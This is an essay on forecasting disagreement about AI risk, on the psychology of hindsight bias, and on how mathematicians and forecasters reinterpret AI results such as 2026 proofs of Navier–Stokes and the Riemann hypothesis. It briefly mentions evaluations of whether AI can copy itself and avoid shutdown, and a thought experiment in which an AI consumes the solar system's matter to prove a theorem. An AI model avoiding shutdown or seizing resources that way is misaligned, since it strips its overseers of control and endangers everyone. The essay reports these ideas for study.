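The concerned and the sceptical have also worked together to find out why they disagree, in a 2023 adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their minds.

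The groups differed mostly about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and differences in values don't explain much of it either. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group, that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

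They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group began from the many species that humans have wiped out. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. One reader suggested that this difference comes more from the positions themselves than from temperament, because only someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that this doesn't make such explanations more reliable.

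In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached similar conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and compare opposing arguments. On existential risk, guests mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts or values. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. About three-quarters of the arguments had at least one unstated premise, so the method relies on guesses about what people left unsaid.

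Beliefs shift this little in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. Only about 34% said that anyone had changed their beliefs, about 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment named evidence that would change their forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would make the sceptics more worried, and a "no" would reassure the concerned group. But the organisers expected the answer to one of these top questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. Most of their disagreement is about events after 2030, so anyone waiting for the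 experts to agree will probably have to wait much longer than that.

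## How hindsight bias works and how strong it is

The participants in that experiment wrote down their forecasts, so in 2030 anyone will be able to check what they expected. Most people keep no such record, so after an event they have to judge how likely it once seemed, and they tend to overestimate it.

Changing one's mind after an event is often just learning. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a patient who sues a doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The later X-ray is useful for treating the patient now, but using it to judge what the first doctor could have known is hindsight bias.

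### Fischhoff's three experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003). His subjects were students at two Israeli universities. In the first experiment, they read about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in country that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

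One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. The British won, so three of these groups read something false. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

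This alone doesn't prove that the students made a mistake, because, as Fischhoff acknowledged, people can learn something from an outcome about how likely it was. If someone knows nothing about such wars and considers every possible set of chances for the four outcomes equally plausible, they should give each outcome 25%. After learning that the British won, they should put the chance of a British victory in another war just like it at (1 + 1) / (1 + 4), or 40%. The students' estimates also started from an average of 25% per outcome and rose only to about 36%.

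The second experiment was a better test. Eighty other students read the passages with an ending and tried to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely, on average, than uninformed students had. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

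The table shows the results for the war. The first figure in each cell comes from students who didn't know the outcome, and the second from students who had read that it happened.

| Outcome | Experiment 1: their own judgment | Experiment 2: trying to ignore the outcome | Experiment 3: guessing others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% → 57.2% | 29.4% → 29.8% | 26.4% → 39.4% |
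| Gurkha victory | 21.3% → 38.4% | 23.5% → 21.7% | 24.5% → 42.6% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% → 48.0% | 34.7% → 31.9% | 29.5% → 26.6% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% → 27.0% | 12.4% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 26.2% |
| Average rise for all events | 10.8 points | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |

People often use the story of the war to illustrate hindsight bias, but students in the second experiment showed almost none when they read it. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance. The second experiment also had no uninformed group of its own. Fischhoff instead reused answers from uninformed students in the first experiment, and for two of the four events those students were at the other university. The third experiment avoided this weakness because its informed and uninformed students came from the same class.

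The endings also changed which facts the students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of students who read that the British won rated this fact 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale of relevance. Students who read no ending rated it 4.28, and those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. In the second experiment, students who tried to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the fact's importance without knowing the outcome.

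Some accounts, including GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, credit the war passage to another 1975 paper, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, on how people remember their own predictions. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

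Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, trace the two main lines of later research to these papers. One concerns how likely an outcome seems once people know it, and the other how they remember their earlier answers.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists now usually divide hindsight bias into three components. People can misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believe the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen"), or believe they saw it coming ("I knew it would happen"). Someone could correctly remember giving an AI breakthrough a 10% chance and still believe it was bound to happen.

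Roese and Vohs think the components build on one another, since claiming to have known that something would happen implies that it was going to happen. They admit that the evidence for this is sparse. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, treat the components as independent, and their results show how much the three can diverge.

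Their 91 participants imagined themselves in 16 everyday situations, such as going to the dentist or baking a birthday cake. They first heard each story without its ending and rated, from 0 to 100, how well they expected it to turn out, how foreseeable the ending was and how far it was already determined. Then they heard the stories again with a good or bad ending, tried to recall what they had expected, and rated how foreseeable and inevitable the ending had been.

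On average, participants' memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the actual ending, but their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and their ratings of inevitability by 8.5. Measuring only memory would therefore have shown hindsight bias, even though the other two components showed the opposite.

Groß and Bayen suggest that the endings seemed less inevitable because the stories didn't explain them. Participants had also expected things to go well, and their ratings fell most after bad endings. Every story got an ending, so the study can't show how much people's memories would have drifted without one.

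People's claims to have foreseen something may also depend on whether anyone could blame them. In one study, manufacturing workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept theirs. But after Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

Roese and Vohs suggest that the difference depends on whether people had control over the outcome. People who might have prevented a bad outcome protect themselves by saying that they couldn't have seen it coming. Bystanders, such as voters, aren't to blame and can claim credit for having foreseen it. Psychologists proposed this explanation after seeing both kinds of result, so it needs independent tests. Groß and Bayen describe the tests so far as mixed and inconclusive.

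### How new facts change old memories

People who can't recall an earlier answer have to reconstruct it, and they seem to do so from what they know now. *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) describes a hypothetical quiz player who guesses that Ethiopia has about 40 million people. The player then learns that the true figure is nearly 129 million and revises their idea of how populous such countries are. A week later, they have forgotten their guess and try to work out what they would have said. Their new knowledge leads them to 70 million, which they mistake for a memory of their original guess.

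Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*. In their first experiment, people estimated the populations of countries, saw the true figures and tried to recall their estimates. They then estimated the populations of countries that hadn't come up before. Their recollections moved towards the truth, and their estimates for the new countries were more accurate than their first estimates. This fits the idea that they had updated their general knowledge, but the two effects could have had separate causes.

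The second experiment distinguished between these possibilities. Some participants saw the true populations of other countries, but not of the countries they had estimated. Their memories of their estimates still moved towards the right answers. Other participants saw the right numbers with a false label, for example as the budgets of films. Their memories didn't move, so seeing a number around the time of recall was not enough to cause the bias.

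In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 300 people, who estimated the sugar in various foods. This time the falsely labelled numbers were the longitudes of European cities. The results were similar, even though people know more about food than about populations.

Updating can't be the whole explanation, because in both studies people's recollections shifted less than their new estimates improved. If people had just made a new estimate and reported it as their original answer, the two changes should have been about equal. Kreis suggests that people also consider how accurate they are likely to have been. Some may also have remembered their original answers, which would have reduced the average shift.

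On this account, hindsight bias is a by-product of learning. The quiz player's next guess about a country will probably be better, but they will also believe their first guess was better than it was.

### How people explain an outcome

After a war or an invention, people are more likely to ask why it happened than to have to recall a number, and searching for causes produces its own bias. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

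Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that people looking ahead can see that many causes might combine to produce many outcomes. Looking back, they start from the one outcome that occurred and trace a few causes that lead to it. They overlook the role of chance and forget that the same causes could have led to a different outcome. Hindsight bias tends to be stronger when the causes they trace make a better story.

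People also mistake how easily they can explain an outcome for how likely it was. In several studies, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than those who had to give ten. Ten reasons are hard to find, and people seem to take that difficulty as a sign that the outcome was less predictable. When researchers gave them another explanation for the difficulty, such as the lighting in the room, the difference between the groups disappeared.

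This helps explain why surprise sometimes weakens hindsight bias and sometimes strengthens it. An outcome that people can't explain doesn't seem foreseeable or inevitable, as Groß and Bayen found with their unexplained endings. If people then find an explanation, the bias can become stronger than usual. Someone surprised by an AI result may therefore find it obvious a week later, after reading how the system did it.

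Fischhoff's first experiment can be reconciled with this, even though the less likely an outcome had looked, the more its estimated odds rose among students who read that it had happened. Each passage contained material for explaining several endings. For example, students could easily attribute a Gurkha victory to the mountains. Part of the pattern may also be statistical. If an uninformed group happened to give an outcome unusually low odds on average, another group would probably have given it higher odds even without knowing the ending.

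### How large the effect is

Two reviews that combined the results of many such studies found effects of similar size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, analysed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. For groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

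Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events or case histories, so the effect on how people judge history or technology is probably smaller than the average of 0.39. The average also leaves out results whose size the original researchers did not report. If those were mostly small, the average is too high.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. In a second study, they repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff about the results of scientific studies with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of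 experimental surprises*.

In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect size was only 0.12. They concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

To make these numbers easier to compare, the last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. This assumes that both groups' answers follow a bell curve. With no bias, the chance would be 50%.

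| Source | Size of the evidence | Effect, in standard deviations | Chance that the informed person gives the higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | about 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, second study | 608 people | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |

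FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto in 2024. Its title and main finding are worded almost exactly like those of Seda and colleagues, so it may be an earlier report of the same data and shouldn't be counted as a second failure until that is checked. The first study by Chen and colleagues and the Brazilian study average about 0.44 when weighted by number of participants, which is not far from the 2004 figure. But the two results differ greatly, and nobody has established why. Fischhoff's own results for the war show that the same procedure can produce a large bias with one passage and almost none with another.

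Hindsight bias is probably real but modest, and it varies a good deal with the situation. It can still matter. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that it might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the circumstances, and possibly of none. On a jury of twelve, that upper limit is about one to three jurors. But an effect of this size gives little reason to accuse a particular person of hindsight bias, since many people who say they expected something did expect it.

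### Whether anything reduces it

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his look back at the 1975 experiments, that warnings have "no discernible effect". Expertise may not help much either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the task well, but Guilbault and colleagues, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation.

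Roese and Vohs recommend a method called considering the opposite, in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study, doctors read a patient's symptoms, considered diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which one was correct. The doctors who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

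Listing two or three alternative outcomes works better than listing ten. People who try to list ten will struggle, and they may take the struggle as proof that nothing else could have happened. Imagining alternatives can also backfire when it supplies a neat cause for what happened. For example, someone who thinks a tennis player would have won if she had trained harder has found a reason why she was bound to lose.

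The 2004 meta-analysis is less encouraging, because studies in which researchers tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. That comparison may combine warnings, which don't work, with better methods. It is also weaker evidence about any single method than the study of doctors, because it compares results from different studies, whereas the doctors all took part in the same one.

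Another approach is to ask people for their earlier view again without showing them the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had 90 people judge short scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, scientists treated a hurricane with a chemical that could make it stronger or weaker. People who saw the actual outcome, but tried to answer as if they had not, gave it an average probability of 58.9%, compared with 49.8% among those who had not seen it. When the first group read the same scenario again without the outcome, their average fell to 49.2%.

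Salmen and colleagues conclude that people can give an unbiased judgment even when they know the outcome. They think people who are shown the outcome assume the researcher wants them to take it into account. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who know which of two things happened can seem ignorant by answering 50%, which was also the average answer of people who didn't know. A scenario whose likely outcome was obvious in advance would be a harder test.

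All the participants had read about hindsight bias beforehand, and they still showed it when they could see the outcome. The 64 who returned two weeks later tended to repeat whichever answer they had given last, whether or not it was biased. If this also happens outside the laboratory, what people say about their expectations soon after an event may shape what they later believe they expected.

### What a written forecast can fix

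The most direct remedy for misremembering a forecast is to write it down beforehand. Someone who wrote down 10% can look it up, however confident they now remember being. But a number doesn't record how the situation looked at the time, and Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered as well as about probabilities. A forecaster who also writes down their main reasons, and what they expect to see if they are wrong, can later compare these notes with whatever explanation seems convincing by then.

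Scientists have a formal version of this called preregistration, in which they record their predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results. Its supporters, including the psychologist Brian Nosek, have argued that it protects researchers from hindsight bias. To test this, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how much they had expected their results (*Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, 2026).

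In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin reports a correlation of −0.01 between preregistering a study and finding its results expected. Given the sample size, a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 in either direction is unlikely. Blank and colleagues say the result surprised them, and that psychologists seem to have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

Other explanations are possible because the researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have differed in other ways, for example by testing safer predictions. Those who didn't may have left no record of what they expected, so the study can't show how biased they were. Blank and colleagues also measured how expected the results seemed, which is closer to foreseeability than to memory. A researcher could look up a prediction, see that it was wrong, and still feel that the result made sense all along.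 So a written forecast is still useful for checking what someone predicted, even if it doesn't change how obvious the result feels.

### A past without surprises

Hindsight bias can make people overconfident. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which researchers led people to feel they had known the results of horse races all along. Those people became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. In another study, investment bankers who showed more hindsight bias earned less, though this is only a correlation.

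In 2025, Fischhoff warned that people who underestimate how much an event has taught them could find the future full of surprises even though the past seems to have had none. He had made a similar argument in 1975, and Yudkowsky later used his work to explain why people who think the past was predictable see little reason to change their beliefs.

When students made predictions about Nixon's trips, many events they considered extremely unlikely, or even impossible, did occur. But when they later recalled their predictions, almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. A student who relied on memory would have concluded that events they call very unlikely hardly ever happen, although their written predictions showed that such events often did.

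Blank, Musch and Pohl noted in 2007 that surprisingly few researchers had directly studied whether hindsight bias stops people from learning. The experiments on populations and sugar suggest that people do learn about the subject, though they may not learn how wrong they were. The quiz player who now remembers guessing 70 million for Ethiopia knows more about populations than before, but thinks the first guess was a little over half the true figure, when it was less than a third. The player will therefore allow too little room for error in the next guess.

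## How people reinterpret AI achievements after they happen

Many mathematicians and forecasters had publicly predicted what AI would do before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Unlike the quiz player, they can't change their original predictions unnoticed, because anyone can compare those predictions with what they say now.

People who seem unimpressed by an AI result may have different reasons. Some say they expected it, which is hindsight bias if they didn't. Others say it doesn't count. This is often the AI effect, the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Some have heard so much AI news that they are used to it. Others have learned that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought, and they are right to be less impressed.

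| Reaction | What to look up | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "I expected it" | The probability or date the person gave beforehand | It is hindsight bias if they gave a low probability or a much later date |
| "It doesn't count" | What they said a machine would have to do | It is the AI effect if the machine did that and they have since added a condition |
| Growing used to it | What they said such a result would mean | It is harmless if they still draw that conclusion and only the excitement has gone |
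| Justified revision | The ability they said the task required | It is justified if the machine did the task without that ability |

These tests can't convict or clear someone who said nothing beforehand, which includes most people.

Even a specialist who expected a result may have expected only part of it. *Finite-time blowup*, a September 2026 post on the mathematician's blog Quomodocumque, recalls many experts saying over the years that the Navier–Stokes equations probably break down. In 2014, Fields Medalist Terence Tao proposed a possible way to prove this, as Scientific American reported. It was also no surprise that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A mathematician can honestly say "I thought so" about both answers without having expected a machine to find them in 2026.

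People who have grown used to AI advances can be hard to tell from people who saw them coming. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) complained that something massive happened every time he was ready to write about the subject, and wondered what next week's breakthrough would be. He was getting used to breakthroughs, but he had also learned to expect more of them. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he felt only a "small lurch" at the proof. There is evidence that he saw it coming, since he had told his readers in December 2024 to feel the shock of such a proof in advance, but he admits that the timing still surprised him.

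### Chess and Go

The computer scientist Larry Tesler described the AI effect in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but he writes in *Adages and Coinages* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

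The misquotation is closer to a point Pamela McCorduck made in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. She called it an "odd paradox" that useful AI programs soon became part of whatever field used them, which left AI researchers with only the problems they hadn't solved. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. A bank that calls its fraud detector "software" may just be using the ordinary word. Tesler and McCorduck both offered observations rather than experiments, and people who work on AI have an interest in seeing its successes counted.

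Chess is the usual example of the AI effect, but it is also the best example of people being right to revise what they thought an achievement showed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It used 480 specially designed chess chips to search enormous numbers of positions.

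Hofstadter had named the ability he thought chess required, and Deep Blue won without it. People who had agreed with him were right to conclude that chess was weaker evidence of intelligence than they had believed. Some researchers had already seen this. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

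How far people revise their beliefs also matters. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a new machine was generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine was ten times as likely as any other to beat the world champion. If the machine wins, they should raise their estimate to 71%. If they then learn that it won by searching, and that searching works equally well without general intelligence, they should return to 20%, but go no lower.

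A computer's win at Go was harder to explain away, because Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach and people often said that good players relied on intuition. A few months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat humans at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. It had learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself, and a successor learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi starting with only the rules.

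People who had said that Go required general intelligence could decide that it didn't, as they had with chess, because AlphaGo could only play Go. But people who had said that Go required a feel for positions, and that computers lacked one, should have concluded that computers now had one or had something that worked as well.

### Before and after the 2026 proofs

When the mathematician Alain Connes helped to launch the Millennium Prizes in 2000, he said the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. AI has since solved two of them, the second with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and computers have checked both proofs.

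A few people rejected the Riemann proof outright. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* describes a physics graduate student who announced a possibly fatal flaw on the day the proof came out. She kept insisting that it failed even after two groups of specialists had confirmed it, and some accounts with large followings shared her claims. Outright rejection is a fifth reaction, and the easiest to test, because anyone with enough computing time can run the checker.

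In December 2025, Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* quoted Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, comparing AI mathematics with chess before Deep Blue. He said computers were doing what people already knew how to do and had not yet produced "a proof of a theorem that no human can prove". Less than a year later, he was on the team that verified the Riemann proof. He told *The Economist*, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted, that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. He has kept to the standard he set in 2025, and the proof comes very close to meeting it. The only doubt is that a human might have got there eventually, since Alpöge steered Claude for much of the way and another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has an unfinished 900-page attempt made without AI.

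Gary Marcus also set a standard in advance. In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher seemed to announce that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had only found existing solutions online. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus rightly attacked the announcement but agreed that really solving a whole bunch of the problems "would indeed be a big deal". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, and in October the company released about 700 new results at once. Anyone who shared Marcus's standard in 2025 should be impressed by now, even if only some of those results concern Erdős's problems.

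Tao's statements are harder to sum up. In the same Live Science article, he predicted that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones, which is close to what happened. But in mid-October 2026 he said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". About ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the full result. The full proof came 35 days after Tao's remark. Quoting either forecast alone would misrepresent his record.

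In a March interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Tao also predicted that within a decade AI would do much of what fills mathematicians' time and papers today, and that mathematicians would then find that this "wasn't the most important part of what we do". He pointed out that they once spent their days solving differential equations by hand, then moved on to other problems when computers took over. Because Tao said this beforehand, he can't be accused of moving the goalposts later. But if the most important part is always whatever machines haven't taken over, no achievement by a machine could show that he was wrong.

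Others did not play down their surprise. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never thought he would see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist, wrote in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that AI was working at a level many mathematicians had not expected for years or decades. Because of AI's success, he openly calls for a change in what universities and journals reward, with more weight on judgment and less on the number of results.

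### Whether an answer is a solution

The most common complaint about the proofs is that nobody understands them. Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

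The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede developed this complaint into an argument after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They distinguish two meanings of "proof". A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding them. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a huge one without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, so De Toffoli and Duede call OpenAI's result an answer that may not yet be a solution. They also deny that a human mathematician's illuminating argument is a solution if it has gaps.

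Mathematicians valued understanding before 2026. De Toffoli and Duede cite a 1994 essay in which William Thurston, another Fields medallist, measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly. They also quote the Clay Institute, which says a Navier–Stokes proof would matter because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao described the danger of a company solving Navier–Stokes by a vast hidden computation that added almost nothing to mathematics, in posts that eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) collects. However, according to Understanding AI, there were already rumours by that day that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems, so he may have been responding to them. On 9 October, six weeks before the Riemann proof, he argued more broadly that solving problems is only a means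 to other ends, in a lecture that The Indian Express reported.

But mathematicians seldom required understanding before calling a problem solved. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Its proof relies on a computer checking a large number of cases. Tao told Patel that no one has found a conceptually elegant proof, but he still described the problem as basically solved. In the same interview, he said he was not very worried about an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians could take it apart and study the pieces. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience admits that over the past century the field came to give more prestige to solutions and proofs than to understanding.

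So De Toffoli and Duede are defending an old value but applying it more strictly than before. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that the institute has not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician quoted in the same article, goes further and says that the AI-generated proof isn't mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison is fair if the process of finding a proof was always what mattered. But Connes had said, in effect, that AI couldn't prove this result, and the proof refutes that claim.

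One advantage of De Toffoli and Duede's standard is that AI could meet it. They expect future systems to produce proofs that are both certified and intelligible, and the Riemann proof may become intelligible too. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had cut it from 17 million lines of code to about 76,000 by the end of November. De Toffoli and Duede add that even then AI would not have "solved mathematics", because mathematicians also form concepts, choose questions and train their successors. This is true, but it was equally true before September, and no proof could count against it.

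Whether people will discount the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as they discounted computer chess depends on what is in the proof. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure it needed either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If the proof contains neither, the problem was easier than it looked, and mathematicians will be right to count the proof as weaker evidence of mathematical creativity. If it contains either, AI has helped make the kind of advance that made the problem valuable. Keating found mostly familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof but thinks the new proof uses "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell. People could also discount Deep Blue because it could only play chess, but they can't dismiss Claude for that reason, since it also writes software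 and answers questions on almost any subject.

### Claims of vindication

People who warned about AI should face the same tests. After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Yudkowsky wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

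The Riemann hypothesis does appear in earlier writing about AI risk, but as a harmless-sounding goal that leads to disaster, not as a problem whose proof would warn that disaster is near. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a scenario in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Any other hard problem would work in its place. The scenario may come from Marvin Minsky, and Bostrom used a version of it in *Superintelligence*.

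Yudkowsky's own writing supports him better. In December 2024 he told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He said they would predictably get that news if they lived long enough, so they might as well feel that way now. He named the result almost two years ahead, but he gave no date, so a proof in 2045 would have fit his prediction just as well. He had long since disowned his earlier forecast of AI by 2025. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says Yudkowsky has warned for decades that AI might soon surpass people and then kill them all. For most of those decades "soon" was wrong, and no mathematical proof can show whether he is right that AI might kill everyone.

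Other people did give dates. On 21 December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that there would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. One win can't show how good a forecaster he is.

A writer called Myk came even closer with a story, posted in July 2026, in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, one day after Alpöge's announcement and the same day that the specialists confirmed it. But in the story the proof fits in a tweet, and by the following February someone has overturned Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is a proved result. When enough people post dates, one will probably be nearly right, and no one would have remembered this story if its date had been wrong.

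Believers can also read too much into a success. If the proof is a warning, every year without such a proof should have been slightly reassuring. Mowshowitz accepted this in 2024, when he told his readers to undo some of their shock each day that the expected date moved further away. Yudkowsky now says that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including building better AI. Understanding AI points out that the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky has given no date for this prediction either, so critics can't yet judge whether he is right.

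### From one surprise to the next

Fischhoff and Yudkowsky's argument about people who remember a past without surprises explains how forecasters can keep underestimating AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of proving some theorem by 2028, and it does so in 2026. The forecaster reads how the system did it, finds the explanation convincing, and later remembers having said 30%. A 30% chance coming true is hardly a surprise, so the forecaster sees nothing to correct and gives AI a 10% chance of proving the next theorem too.

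The AI effect can also lead people to believe that their forecast never failed, because they can decide that the result wasn't real mathematics without misremembering anything.

Psychologists have measured two parts of this loop: how people's memories of their forecasts drift, and how much more confident people are when they feel they knew the results all along. But those experiments covered subjects such as politics, populations and horse races. The same thing may happen with AI results, and may make the next AI forecast worse, though both claims are conjecture.

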